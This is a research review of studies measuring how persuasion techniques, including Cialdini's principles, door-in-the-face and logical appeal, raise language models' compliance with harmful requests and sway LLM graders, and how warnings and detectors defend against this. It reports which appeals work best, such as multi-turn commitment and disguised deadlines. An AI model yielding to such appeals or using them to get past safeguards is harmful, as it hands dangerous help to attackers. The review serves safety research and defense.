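If an appeal had no effect, the score would rise in about half the cases by chance. Appeals to majority opinion and pity raised it no more often than that. GPT-4o gave lower scores to solutions that claimed majority support, so it may already penalize some obvious attempts at persuasion without being warned about them.

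The wording of the messages explains some of these differences. Most of the pity messages admit that the solution has flaws, which is a good reason for a lower score. The reciprocity messages claim that the solution is clear and well organized, and the grading instructions list clarity as a criterion. That claim could raise the score even if the appeal to return a favor had no effect.

Hwang and colleagues then added a one-sentence instruction to ignore attempts to win a higher score through persuasion and to grade only the quality of the solution. They report that, of the seven appeals, the instruction partly reduced the effects of consistency and pity but did not work against identity or reciprocity. Like the warning from Zhao and colleagues, the instruction names no appeal, so the result suggests that a general warning can protect against some appeals better than others.

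However, the differences between appeals are too small to support a firm conclusion. The researchers tested the instruction on one grader, Qwen 2.5 14B, and one set of questions. Without the instruction, consistency messages raised that grader's average score from 3.57 to 3.63, pity raised it to 3.58, and identity and reciprocity raised it to 3.59. The test therefore compares how much the instruction reduced effects of only 0.01 to 0.06 points, over at most 100 questions. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions (an assumed value), the margin of error for each average change would be about 0.1 points, which is larger than any of these effects.

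Still, the instruction might have worked better against consistency because of its wording. It refers to attempts to get a higher score, and two of the five consistency messages mention high scores that the grader supposedly gave before. None of the identity or reciprocity messages mentions a high score. This suggests that a warning meant to be general can still work better against appeals that resemble its wording. But the pity messages don't mention high scores either, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

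Asking the grader to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible to persuasion. Hwang and colleagues found that it often included the persuasive language in its justification for the score. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning made models more resistant, but their task was different. Their models had already answered the question correctly, so they had an answer to defend. The grader had to find the errors in a solution written to look right, and if it found none, it could rely on a claim that an expert had checked the solution.

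### Specific or general warnings

None of these studies compared a specific warning with a general one on the same model. *Proactive Defense* (2025), which examined how well language models detect persuasion techniques, argues for specific defenses. It found that GPT models were good at detecting appeals to authority and false dilemmas, while Mistral, an open model, was more sensitive to emotional manipulation. If a model tends to miss emotional appeals, a warning that names them might help more than a general instruction to watch for manipulation.

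*Proactive Defense* also recommends training detectors on messages that mix several techniques, and the grading experiments support this. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the grader, consistency messages alone raised scores by an average of 2.4 percent and identity messages alone by 1.5 percent. Together they raised scores by 7.8 percent, about twice the sum of the separate effects. A warning that works against each appeal separately could therefore fail against a combination, and Hwang and colleagues tested their instruction only on single appeals.

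To find out whether a list narrows attention or teaches general suspicion, researchers could run a detector with three prompts: one with no list, one with the full list, and one with a single technique removed. They would test all three on jailbreaks that use only the removed technique. If N, F and P are the detection rates with no list, the full list and the partial list, the share of the list's benefit that remains is

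(P − N) / (F − N)

Suppose the detector catches 60 percent of these jailbreaks with no list and 80 percent with the full list. If it catches 75 percent with the partial list, three quarters of the benefit remains, which would be evidence of general suspicion. If it catches only 50 percent, the partial list is worse than no list, which would be consistent with narrowed attention. The researchers would also need to run all three prompts on harmless requests that use the removed technique, to check that the detector isn't just flagging more conversations.

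## Which of Cialdini's seven principles still work on reasoning models

In May 2026, Meincke and colleagues published a test of three reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All seven of Cialdini's principles still raised compliance with requests for help in making regulated drugs, and the average rate rose from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. Persuasion worked even though these models write out their reasoning before each answer, which might have helped them notice manipulation without a warning to look for it. The researchers added no defense of their own, so the figures measure how much persuasion gets past the vendors' built-in safeguards.

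### Requests that models sometimes refuse

The researchers started from US government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals and grouped the substances by type. They tried every candidate in a pilot, then chose one from each of six groups, taking only requests that the models neither always refused nor always granted. With 500 conversations for each combination, the total was

3 models × 6 requests × 7 principles × 2 prompt types × 500 = 126,000 conversations

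Differences in persuasion are easier to see on requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes fulfills. If it always refuses, slightly stronger persuasion may have no visible effect, and if it always complies, persuasion can't increase compliance. Because the requests were chosen this way, 35.3 percent is not an estimate of how often these models help with dangerous requests in general.

The size of the lift depends on this choice too. Suppose persuasion multiplies the odds of compliance, meaning the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal, by a fixed number R. If c is the compliance rate with the control prompt, then

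rate with persuasion = R × c / (1 − c + R × c)

The overall results give an R of 1.93, which adds 16 points to a starting rate of 35.3 percent but less than one point to a starting rate of 1 percent. Persuasion might therefore add very little to a single attempt at a request that models almost always refuse, but nearly doubling a small chance of success still helps an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

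Meincke and colleagues call the three systems frontier models, but all are smaller and cheaper than their vendors' flagships, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

### What the controls hold constant

For each principle, the researchers wrote one persuasive prompt and one matched control. Both authority prompts include a famous scientist and a stranger, but the stranger asks the question in the control and the scientist asks it in the persuasive version. Since the famous name appears in both, its presence alone can't explain a difference. The unity pair changes a stranger into a sister. The liking pair replaces a neutral remark about earlier discussions with praise for the model's clear explanations.

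Several of these prompts also give the model a role to play. Role play can weaken refusals by itself, but both sides of the comparison use it, so the lift mostly excludes its effect. Still, the results for these principles come from role play, where persuasion may work differently than in ordinary conversation.

The control prompt matches the persuasive prompt much less closely for commitment. In the example that Meincke and colleagues print, the control is the bare request, while the persuasive version first has the model answer an easier, related question. The persuasive version is therefore longer, has more messages and already contains a complete answer to a similar question. Any of these differences could raise compliance even if the model had no tendency to act consistently. A control that began with an exchange on an unrelated subject would have been a closer match.

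### Three levels of compliance

Newer models often give part of an answer instead of refusing outright. The researchers therefore coded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance (it named materials but withheld key details such as quantities), or full compliance (it gave a substantive procedure with specifics). *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity," which suggests they include partial answers. If so, the rise to 51.3 percent doesn't show how many more conversations produced usable instructions.

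A language model coded the conversations. Two people independently rated a random sample, which Dolan puts at 70 conversations, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. With a sample of 70, the true correlation is plausibly between about 0.6 and 0.8. The model could also be consistently too generous and still correlate well with the human ratings.

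Such errors affect the lift less than they affect the rates. Let s be the share of compliant answers that the judge codes as compliant, and f the share of refusals that it wrongly codes as compliant. If both are the same for persuasive and control prompts, then

measured lift = (s − f) × true lift

Using invented values of 90 percent for s and 10 percent for f, a true lift of 20 points would appear as 16. An imperfect judge would normally make persuasion look weaker. It could exaggerate the effect only if its errors differed between the two conditions, for instance if persuaded models write vaguer answers that the judge misclassifies as help.

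### Lifts and odds ratios

Each row of the table covers 18,000 conversations, pooled over the three models and six requests. The odds ratio is the odds of compliance with the persuasive prompt divided by the odds with the control. For commitment, it is (0.83 / 0.17) / (0.47 / 0.53), or about 5.5.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive prompt | Lift (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
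| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |

Odds ratios help correct for the large differences in control rates, since a prompt that starts at 57 percent has less room to rise than one that starts at 23 percent. The correction changes little here. Commitment is well ahead on both measures, followed by unity and social proof. The other four principles are too close to rank, because their odds ratios lie between 1.4 and 1.6 and rounding in the published percentages could move some of them by 0.1.

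Chance doesn't explain even the smallest lifts, because with 9,000 conversations per condition, the margin of error is about 1.3 points. But those conversations repeat one pair of prompts, adapted to six requests. They measure the effect of that wording precisely and provide little evidence about other ways of expressing the same principle. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the principles.

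The lifts were positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 were statistically significant. If persuasion had no effect and the combinations were independent, 21 positive results would occur about once in two million studies. Some individual lifts were far from the average for their principle. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one of the requests 6 percent of the time when a stranger asked and 66 percent when a sister did. That lift of 60 points compares with an average of 22 for unity, so the other 17 combinations of model and request must average about 20 points for this principle.

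### Some persuasive prompts did worse than a plain request

All seven control prompts contain the same requests and were given to the same models, yet compliance ranges from 19 to 57 percent. This 38-point spread comes from wording that was supposed to be neutral, and it is slightly larger than the increase in compliance from commitment, the strongest principle.

The bare request, which is the control for commitment, succeeded 47 percent of the time. The persuasive prompts for liking, reciprocity and authority did worse, at 26, 31 and 35 percent, and unity did about as well, at 45 percent. Only scarcity, social proof and commitment clearly beat the bare request.

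These results are compatible with the positive lifts because each lift compares a persuasive prompt only with its own control. The authority prompt worked better when the scientist asked, but the invented scene in both versions may have made the models more cautious. The matched control is the right comparison for studying how persuasion affects a model, but a developer who wants to know which prompts threaten a deployed system also needs the comparison with a plain request.

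The control for social proof also contains some persuasion, because it describes the subject as common in university courses, which makes the request sound normal. It had the highest compliance of all the controls. The 19-point lift measures only the added effect of saying that students commonly look for such answers, so it may understate the full effect of presenting a request as normal.

### The larger effects of 2025

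The same group had run a preliminary study a year earlier. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model without a reasoning step, in 28,000 conversations. The user asked the model for an insult in half of them and for help making a restricted drug in the other half. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 percent.

The insult request is a harmless example of commitment. GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk 19 percent of the time when asked directly, but every time when it had first agreed to use the milder "bozo."

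| Principle | Insult: control → persuasive | Drug: control → persuasive | Average lift, 2025 | Lift, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 65.5 | 10 |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% | 90.2 | 36 |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 10.5 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 8.6 | 7 |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 50.5 | 9 |
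| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 11.0 | 19 |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 34.5 | 22 |

Authority fell from second place to fourth, and social proof moved ahead of scarcity. Only commitment's lead looks stable. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with requests involving three more insults and two more drugs. Commitment again raised compliance most reliably, while the order of the other principles changed from request to request.

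A principle can seem to fail when the model already complies without it, as happened with liking. Flattery had no effect on the drug request because GPT-4o mini already complied 99.9 percent of the time with the control, which had a friendly opening but no praise for the model. The bare request succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time, so without a matched control, the researchers would have credited flattery with a rise of 99 points.

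### Why the smaller lift doesn't isolate reasoning

The average lift fell from about 39 points in the preliminary study to 16 in the later one. Reasoning may not explain the drop, because almost everything else changed too, including the models, their vendors, the requests, the wording of the prompts and the scoring, which was yes or no in the preliminary study.

Meincke and colleagues cite two of these differences as possible explanations: the earlier model was smaller and did not reason, and an insult is an easier request than a drug recipe. The second explanation doesn't fit the earlier data. GPT-4o mini complied with the control prompts less often for the insult (28.1 percent) than for the drug (38.5 percent), and persuasion raised compliance by almost the same amount for both (39 and 38 points). The choice of requests still mattered, since the average increase on the same model was only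 28 points for the five additional requests.

A pilot test on GPT-4o is stronger evidence against crediting reasoning. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini but also lacks a reasoning step. The 2025 study tried 49 combinations of request and principle on it. In 12 of them, GPT-4o complied with the control every time, and in ten it never complied with either prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 percent. The excluded combinations could not show a positive lift, so the average over all 49 was at most

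27/49 × 10.4 = 5.7 points

A model without reasoning was therefore less affected than the three reasoning models tested later, which shows that the lift from persuasion can shrink a great deal even in a model without reasoning. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes models easier to persuade, because the requests differed and the later study deliberately avoided such extremes.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to give the same model the same prompts with reasoning on and off. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) made this kind of comparison for moral choices. In a triage task, reasoning reduced the influence of social pressure, such as emotional appeals and statements of what the user prefers, by an average of 65 percent. On questions about social bias, the reduction was only 5 to 26 percent. In both tasks,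 reasoning more than tripled the influence of worked examples in the prompt. The reasoning traces suggest that the models discounted social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of what the task required.

This may help explain why commitment remained so effective. The persuasive version contains a similar question that the model has already answered in full, which resembles a worked example. A reasoning model might treat that exchange as evidence that such answers are acceptable in this conversation. If so, reasoning could weaken flattery while strengthening commitment. The triage and bias tasks did not involve refusals, so this explanation still needs to be tested on harmful requests.

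Meincke and colleagues conclude that susceptibility comes from patterns the models absorbed during training, below the level of explicit reasoning. Their results show that reasoning does not make these models immune to persuasion. But the study had no condition with reasoning turned off, so it can't show whether reasoning reduced the effect, left it unchanged or redirected it toward other appeals.

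### When a model notices the flattery

The reasoning models sometimes identified an appeal in their deliberations. In the liking condition, one trace included "The user is trying to butter me up." Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, and that models may openly reject time pressure. They therefore had to make some prompts subtler. For scarcity, they presented the deadline as one routine detail among many so that it would not look like a trick.

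The researchers had adapted at least some of the prompts after seeing obvious versions fail, so the 21 positive lifts do not come from a random sample of what users might write. Clumsier appeals might have produced no lift or a negative one. But a skilled attacker would also revise prompts that fail, so the study may describe such an attacker quite well.

Small average lifts could also hide a strong effect in conversations where the model notices nothing. If the model recognizes the appeal in a share r of conversations, then

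average lift = r × lift when recognized + (1 − r) × lift when unrecognized

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognizes flattery in 30 percent of conversations and that its compliance in those falls 15 points below the control. Flattery would then have to raise compliance by about 16 points in the other 70 percent to produce the observed average increase of 7 points. In that case, liking would work fairly well when the model didn't recognize it, and the small average increase would be poor evidence that models resist subtle praise.

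This design can't show whether recognizing one appeal helps a model resist another, because each persuasive conversation used only one principle. The account of scarcity gives some reason to doubt that it does. If models reject an obvious deadline but accept a disguised one, their resistance doesn't even extend to every form of the same principle, so it would be surprising if spotting praise protected them against a request from a sister. But Meincke and Shapiro described this pattern in an interview, without figures, so it is weak evidence either way.

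They also told Dolan that citing a survey in which people say the model should do something makes it more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AI systems has no effect. In the preliminary study, however, a social proof appeal that cited the behavior of other language models raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request by 16.5 points. The two findings involve different prompts and probably different models, but they suggest that a defense tested on one version of social proof could fail against another.

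### What built-in safeguards can show about transfer

These experiments compare persuasive prompts with controls on the same model. They do not compare a model before and after a defense, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio from them. We also don't know which appeals the vendors used in safety training. We therefore can't tell whether the lift for liking was small because the vendors had trained their models to resist flattery, because resistance to other appeals carried over, or because this particular compliment was weak.

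The study also covers only some persuasion techniques. Cialdini's principles leave out logical appeal, the most successful technique in the broad scan of GPT-3.5, and the commitment prompts use only foot-in-the-door. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the opposite technique.

However, the commitment result shows how much a summarizer or detector could miss by reading only the latest message. In the printed example, the final message is identical in the control and persuasive conversations, yet average compliance under this principle differs by 36 points between the two conditions.

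## Why model families respond to different appeals

Meincke and colleagues tested three reasoning models from different vendors, and all seven principles raised compliance on each of them, but the same appeals may not work best on all three. A model's susceptibility profile is the ranking of techniques by how much they raise its compliance, and a defense built around one model's profile could miss the appeals that work on another. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a different profile in each of four models. But published profiles also depend on how researchers word the appeals, choose the requests and score the answers, so some apparent differences between families come mostly from the methods rather than the models.

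### Six profiles

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues published profiles of six open models. They used an uncensored language model to reword each of 520 harmful requests seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information it gave. They ranked the principles by average score over all the requests, with 1 as the strongest.

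| Principle | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Phi-4 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Social proof | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Authority | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Unity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Liking | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Commitment | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 |

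The researchers call these rankings "persuasive fingerprints," which makes them sound more distinct than they are. Reciprocity came last on five of the six models, and commitment never rose above fifth. One way to measure the similarity of two rankings is Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a principle's two ranks, then for seven principles

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / 336

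The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over all 15 pairs of models is 0.52, so the rankings are fairly similar. They differ mostly on authority and scarcity.

A model's family name is a poor guide to which other models it resembles. The ranking of persuasion principles for Meta's Llama 2 correlates more strongly with the ranking for Google's Gemma 3 (0.82) than with the one for Meta's own Llama 3 (0.54). The ranking for Vicuna is almost the same as for Llama 2 (0.96), but Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama.

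The two Llama rankings are also the least certain. Even with persuasion, Llama 2's answers scored only 0.072 on average and Llama 3's 0.079. If we assume individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, each principle's average has a margin of error of about 0.02, which is more than a quarter of either model's average. The order of some neighboring principles could easily be due to chance.

Behavior can vary considerably between trials of the same model, as well as between models. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, a forum post, reports both kinds of variation in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure pressures the participant to give increasingly strong shocks. The experiment tested 11 open models in eight conditions, with 30 trials per model in each condition.

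### Seven tries against one

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also report attack success rates, but they made seven persuasive attempts for every plain request. The middle column below shows what the plain success rate would be with seven independent attempts.

| Model | Plain request | Seven tries at the plain rate | Any of seven persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 78% | 71.7% |
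| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5% | 29.4% |

In practice, repeated attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the middle column is probably too high. The rates for Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 are still higher, so extra attempts can't explain their increases. For the other three models, we can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of repetition.

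The paper reports gains of 56 to 97 percent, calculated by dividing the rise in each model's rate by its persuasive rate. For Llama 2, this is (27.69 − 1.54) / 27.69, or 94 percent, although its rate rose 18-fold. Phi-4 has the largest gain by this measure, 97 percent, for a rise of 29 points, while Vicuna's gain is only 73 percent for a rise of 52 points.

The study's two measures rank Llama 3 and Gemma 3 in opposite order on plain requests. Llama 3 is about nine times as vulnerable as Gemma 3 by success rate, but Gemma 3 is five times as vulnerable by average information score. The success rate is the share of requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by a search for refusal phrases. Llama 3 had a success rate of 20 percent but an average score of only 0.019, so its "successful" answers must have scored below 0.1 on average, and most were nearly useless. Gemma 3 had a success rate of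 2.1 percent and an average score of 0.095. Even if every success had scored a perfect 1, they would have contributed only 0.021 to that average, so most of the harmful information came from answers that counted as refusals.

The seven principles also leave out logical appeal, which worked on all six models. The researchers tested it as a comparison, using prompts from existing software. On four of the six models, it succeeded more often than all seven principles combined. For Phi-4, the success rates were 39.2 percent for logical appeal and 29.4 percent for the combined principles.

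### Authority, first and last

Authority came last on Llama 3, but it came first on Llama 3.1 in a more recent study of a different set of techniques. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to reword 300 harmful requests with six of the 40 techniques, then translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Of the three less familiar techniques, anchoring opens with a fact that influences how the rest is read, priming sets a scene that encourages cooperation, and confirmation bias asks the model to agree with something it supposedly already believes. Each prompt was tried once, so the figures are compliance rates, averaged over the four languages.

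| Technique | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nanda 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority endorsement | 78.6% | 75.8% | 82.2% | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Logical appeal | 70.2% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 73.9% | 47.5% |
| Misrepresentation | 75.1% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 33.9% |
| Anchoring | 70.3% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 67.4% | 41.5% |
| Priming | 70.3% | 71.8% | 76.6% | 67.5% | 37.6% |
| Confirmation bias | 57.2% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 62.3% | 31.3% |

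Here, too, all five models share the same least effective technique, confirmation bias. The ranking of the most effective techniques is less certain, because each figure covers 1,200 prompts that are translations of the same 300. The margin of error is between 2.5 and 5 points, depending on how often translations of the same prompt succeed or fail together, and Gemma's top four techniques are within about 3 points of each other.

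Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 responded differently to appeals to authority, probably more because the studies used different prompts than because the model changed. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues define authority as a sense of duty toward people in powerful positions, while Mondal and colleagues define it as citing experts or institutions. A model may have learned to resist orders but still accept citations. The two studies also used different models to write the prompts, different languages and different scoring.

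The language of a prompt can change a technique's rank even when the content is the same. Averaged over the five models, authority endorsement was the strongest technique in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. In English it came fifth of six, nine points behind misrepresentation. A ranking measured in English may not hold for the same model in Bengali.

How well commitment works depends heavily on the format. It ranked fifth or sixth in the six-model study, where the whole appeal had to fit in a single message, but first in the test by Meincke and colleagues, where the model had already answered an easier question.

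The families also look more alike with that format. GPT-5 mini's compliance rose from 32.7 to 65.8 percent with commitment, or 33 points. The average increase across the three models was 36 points, so Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash must have averaged about 37.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion works through similar mechanisms in different model families. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traced how misleading text changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, respond to persuasive keywords and mark one of the options. Later heads then copy the marked option into the answer. This mechanism appeared in several families of open models. Families that share it might still respond to different appeals if different keywords trigger the earlier heads, but this is a guess. The experiments did not cover free-form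 answers or refusals.

### When weak language skill looks like safety

Punjabi had the lowest compliance of the four Indian languages, at 58.6 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for Hindi. Mondal and colleagues warn against reading this as better safety, because a model that writes poor Punjabi may produce an answer too short or muddled to count as harmful.

Llama 3.1's results fit this explanation well. It complied less often in Punjabi than in Hindi (65.1 against 71.6 percent), but it also explicitly refused less often (3.4 against 15.3 percent). Its partial answers tripled to 24.6 percent because it was attempting the requests but answering them badly.

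Mondal and colleagues also told a model to respond in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. Compliance across 180 prompts rose from 68.9 to 82.2 percent. This supports the idea that the model's weak Punjabi had caused some of its earlier failures to comply, but the instruction's wording, "you must always respond in English," may also have discouraged refusals. An instruction to always respond in Punjabi would have been a useful control.

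Nanda, a model adapted from Llama 3 and trained mainly on Hindi and English, is a counterexample. It complied with 68.3 percent of the persuasive prompts in Hindi and 23.2 percent in Punjabi, but most of the gap comes from explicit refusals, which rose from 15.0 percent in Hindi to 55.0 percent in Punjabi. Perhaps Nanda refuses when it has trouble following a prompt. If so, its low compliance in Punjabi would also reflect weak language skill, even though the refusals look the same as those produced by safety training.

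Language skill alone can't explain the differences in compliance. Most of these models are presumably more fluent in English than in Hindi, yet compliance averaged 66.2 percent in English, six points lower than in Hindi. Developers also do most of their safety training in English, so models may be most vulnerable in a language they handle well but have rarely been trained to refuse in. Dolan reports that Meincke and colleagues used only English prompts, so the increases in compliance they found may not hold in other languages.

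In the Indian languages, persuasive requests raised compliance over plain ones by 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3, 31.6 on Gemma 3 and 11.0 on Llama 3.1. Subtracting these increases from the average rates gives plain compliance of about 39, 42 and 58 percent. Mondal and colleagues attribute Llama's small increase to its high starting point, which left less room to rise, but this is only part of the reason. Persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 3.9 on Gemma 3. The same effect on Llama 3.1 would have raised its compliance to 84 percent, but it reached only 69. Llama's many partial answers, which did not count as compliance, may explain some of the shortfall.

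### Whether stronger models follow arguments better

A model has to understand an argument before the argument can sway it. The 40-technique study offers this as a reason why GPT-4 was easier to persuade than the older GPT-3.5. It also fits the finding that supporting a false claim with logic and evidence increased its effect on OpenAI's closed models but not on small open ones.

However, the comparison between the two GPT models is weak evidence. After three passes through all the techniques, persuasion had broken GPT-4 on 88 percent of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 on 86 percent, a difference of one request. After ten passes, it had broken GPT-3.5 on one more request than GPT-4. The study also reports that persuasion had broken GPT-4 on more requests after the first pass, which suggests that GPT-4 took fewer attempts to persuade, but the two models ended up about equally vulnerable.

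Larger models complied less often in the test with Indian languages. On requests involving physical harm, Llama 3.3 70B complied with 46.8 percent of persuasive prompts and GPT-4o mini with 46.1 percent, compared with an average of about 72 percent for the five main models. Greater ability may help a model both understand an appeal and recognize the request's real purpose. Which effect is larger probably depends on how its developers trained it to refuse.

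### Claude in 2024 and 2026

Across these studies, Anthropic's Claude differed most from the other model families. In the 40-technique study, three passes through the techniques got Llama 2 to comply with 68 percent of the requests and the two GPT models with even more, but never worked on Claude 1 or Claude 2. The researchers suggested that training on AI feedback might explain this. In this kind of training, a language model judges which of two answers is better, usually by following written principles, and developers use its judgments in place of some human ratings. AI judges might apply a rule against harmful help more consistently than people do, and might be less likely to reward an answer for being obliging.

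The study did not test this conjecture. Besides its use of AI feedback, Claude differed from the other models in its training text, human feedback and vendor's policies. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their feedback came from humans or AI, then try the same persuasive prompts on both.

By 2026, persuasion worked on a Claude model, Haiku 4.5. All seven principles raised its compliance. At least five of those increases were statistically significant, since only two of the 21 increases across all three models were not.

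The newer results show that persuasion affects at least some Claude models. They don't show that Claude has become easier to persuade, because the older study used more blatant requests and stricter scoring. Claude 2 might have shown similar lifts on the newer test, and Haiku 4.5 might still score zero on the old one. Claude 2's zero also applied only to persuasion, since handwritten fictional setups had succeeded on it more than a thousand times.

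Vendors' models differ in which requests they comply with, even when nobody tries to persuade them. FAR.AI, a research organization, asked recent models to write persuasive messages on extreme topics such as radicalization. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Persuasion might barely raise compliance with such requests in any of these models, since Gemini already complies with almost all of them and the others with almost none. Models with opposite kinds of safety training can therefore show similarly small effects from persuasion.

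### The same retreat with opposite effects

A recent experiment on the door-in-the-face technique separates the effect of an appeal from other reactions to the conversation. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan had nine models refuse a large request and then made a smaller one. The large request was to rank every institution of a certain kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The small one was for an opinion on which of these institutions most deserved a particular criticism. Jordan ran each of the 60 questions ten times per model and condition.

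| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
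| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance, but the other seven are significant. Starting compliance rates don't explain the split, because Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all started between 25 and 30 percent. Capability doesn't explain it either, because compliance rose less in Opus 4.8 than in the older Opus 4.5, and the strongest OpenAI and Google models in the test both became less compliant.

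Jordan also tried a condition in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated subject. This makes it possible to split the change into two parts:

total change = reaction to an unrelated refusal + extra effect of retreating from a related one

For Opus 5, the total effect was 36.5 points, with 16.8 from having refused any earlier request and 19.7 from the retreat itself. For Haiku 4.5, the total was −16.0 points, with −30.5 from the earlier refusal and 14.5 from the retreat. The retreat therefore had a similar effect on both models, but they differed in how they behaved after refusing anything at all. Part of that difference may come from the change of subject. The retreat's effect was positive on all nine models, ranging from 0.7 to 22.8 points.

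A profile based only on total changes would misleadingly list door-in-the-face as Opus 5's weakness and Haiku 4.5's strength. Other profiles measured without matched controls could have the same problem, because a model family may react more to a change in the prompt's length or setting than to the appeal itself.

The result also depends on the type of request. Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused. Most were for usable material, such as instructions or code. None of the six models tested showed a significant gain in compliance, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points. Jordan therefore doesn't regard the technique as a jailbreak. Its single-message form had ranked near the bottom of the 40-technique scan.

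### Moving a defense to another model

In the six-model study, scarcity, social proof and authority are the three strongest appeals on Llama 2, Vicuna and Gemma 3. If a developer trained Llama 2 to resist these three and reused the training examples on Llama 3, the examples would not cover unity, which ranks third on that model. On Phi-4, they would cover authority but not unity or liking, which rank second and third.

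How much protection this costs depends on which techniques account for the successful attacks. Let w be a technique's share of the successful attacks on a model before the defense, and r the proportion of those attacks that the defense stops. If attackers don't change their choice of technique, then

overall reduction = sum of w × r over all techniques

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defense stops 80 percent of attacks that use logic or authority but none that use other techniques. If logic and authority account for 70 percent of successful attacks on one model and 30 percent on another, the defense stops 56 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded on the first and 24 percent on the second. It works equally well against each technique on both models, but it protects the second model less because most successful attacks on that model use other techniques.

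Reusing old examples can also make preference tuning less effective. If the new model already refuses most prompts in the old training set, those examples teach it little about the appeals that do work on it. Developers can avoid this by generating persuasive prompts against the model they want to protect, in each language its users speak.

How well a summarizer works depends less on the target model's profile than on how often the model refuses plain requests, and families differ widely in that. Of the three models for which Mondal and colleagues measured how much persuasion raises compliance, Llama 3.1 complied least often with persuasive prompts in the Indian languages. With a perfect summarizer in front of all three, its compliance would fall only from 69 to 58 percent, making it the most vulnerable of the three. Qwen3's would fall from 78 to 39 percent.
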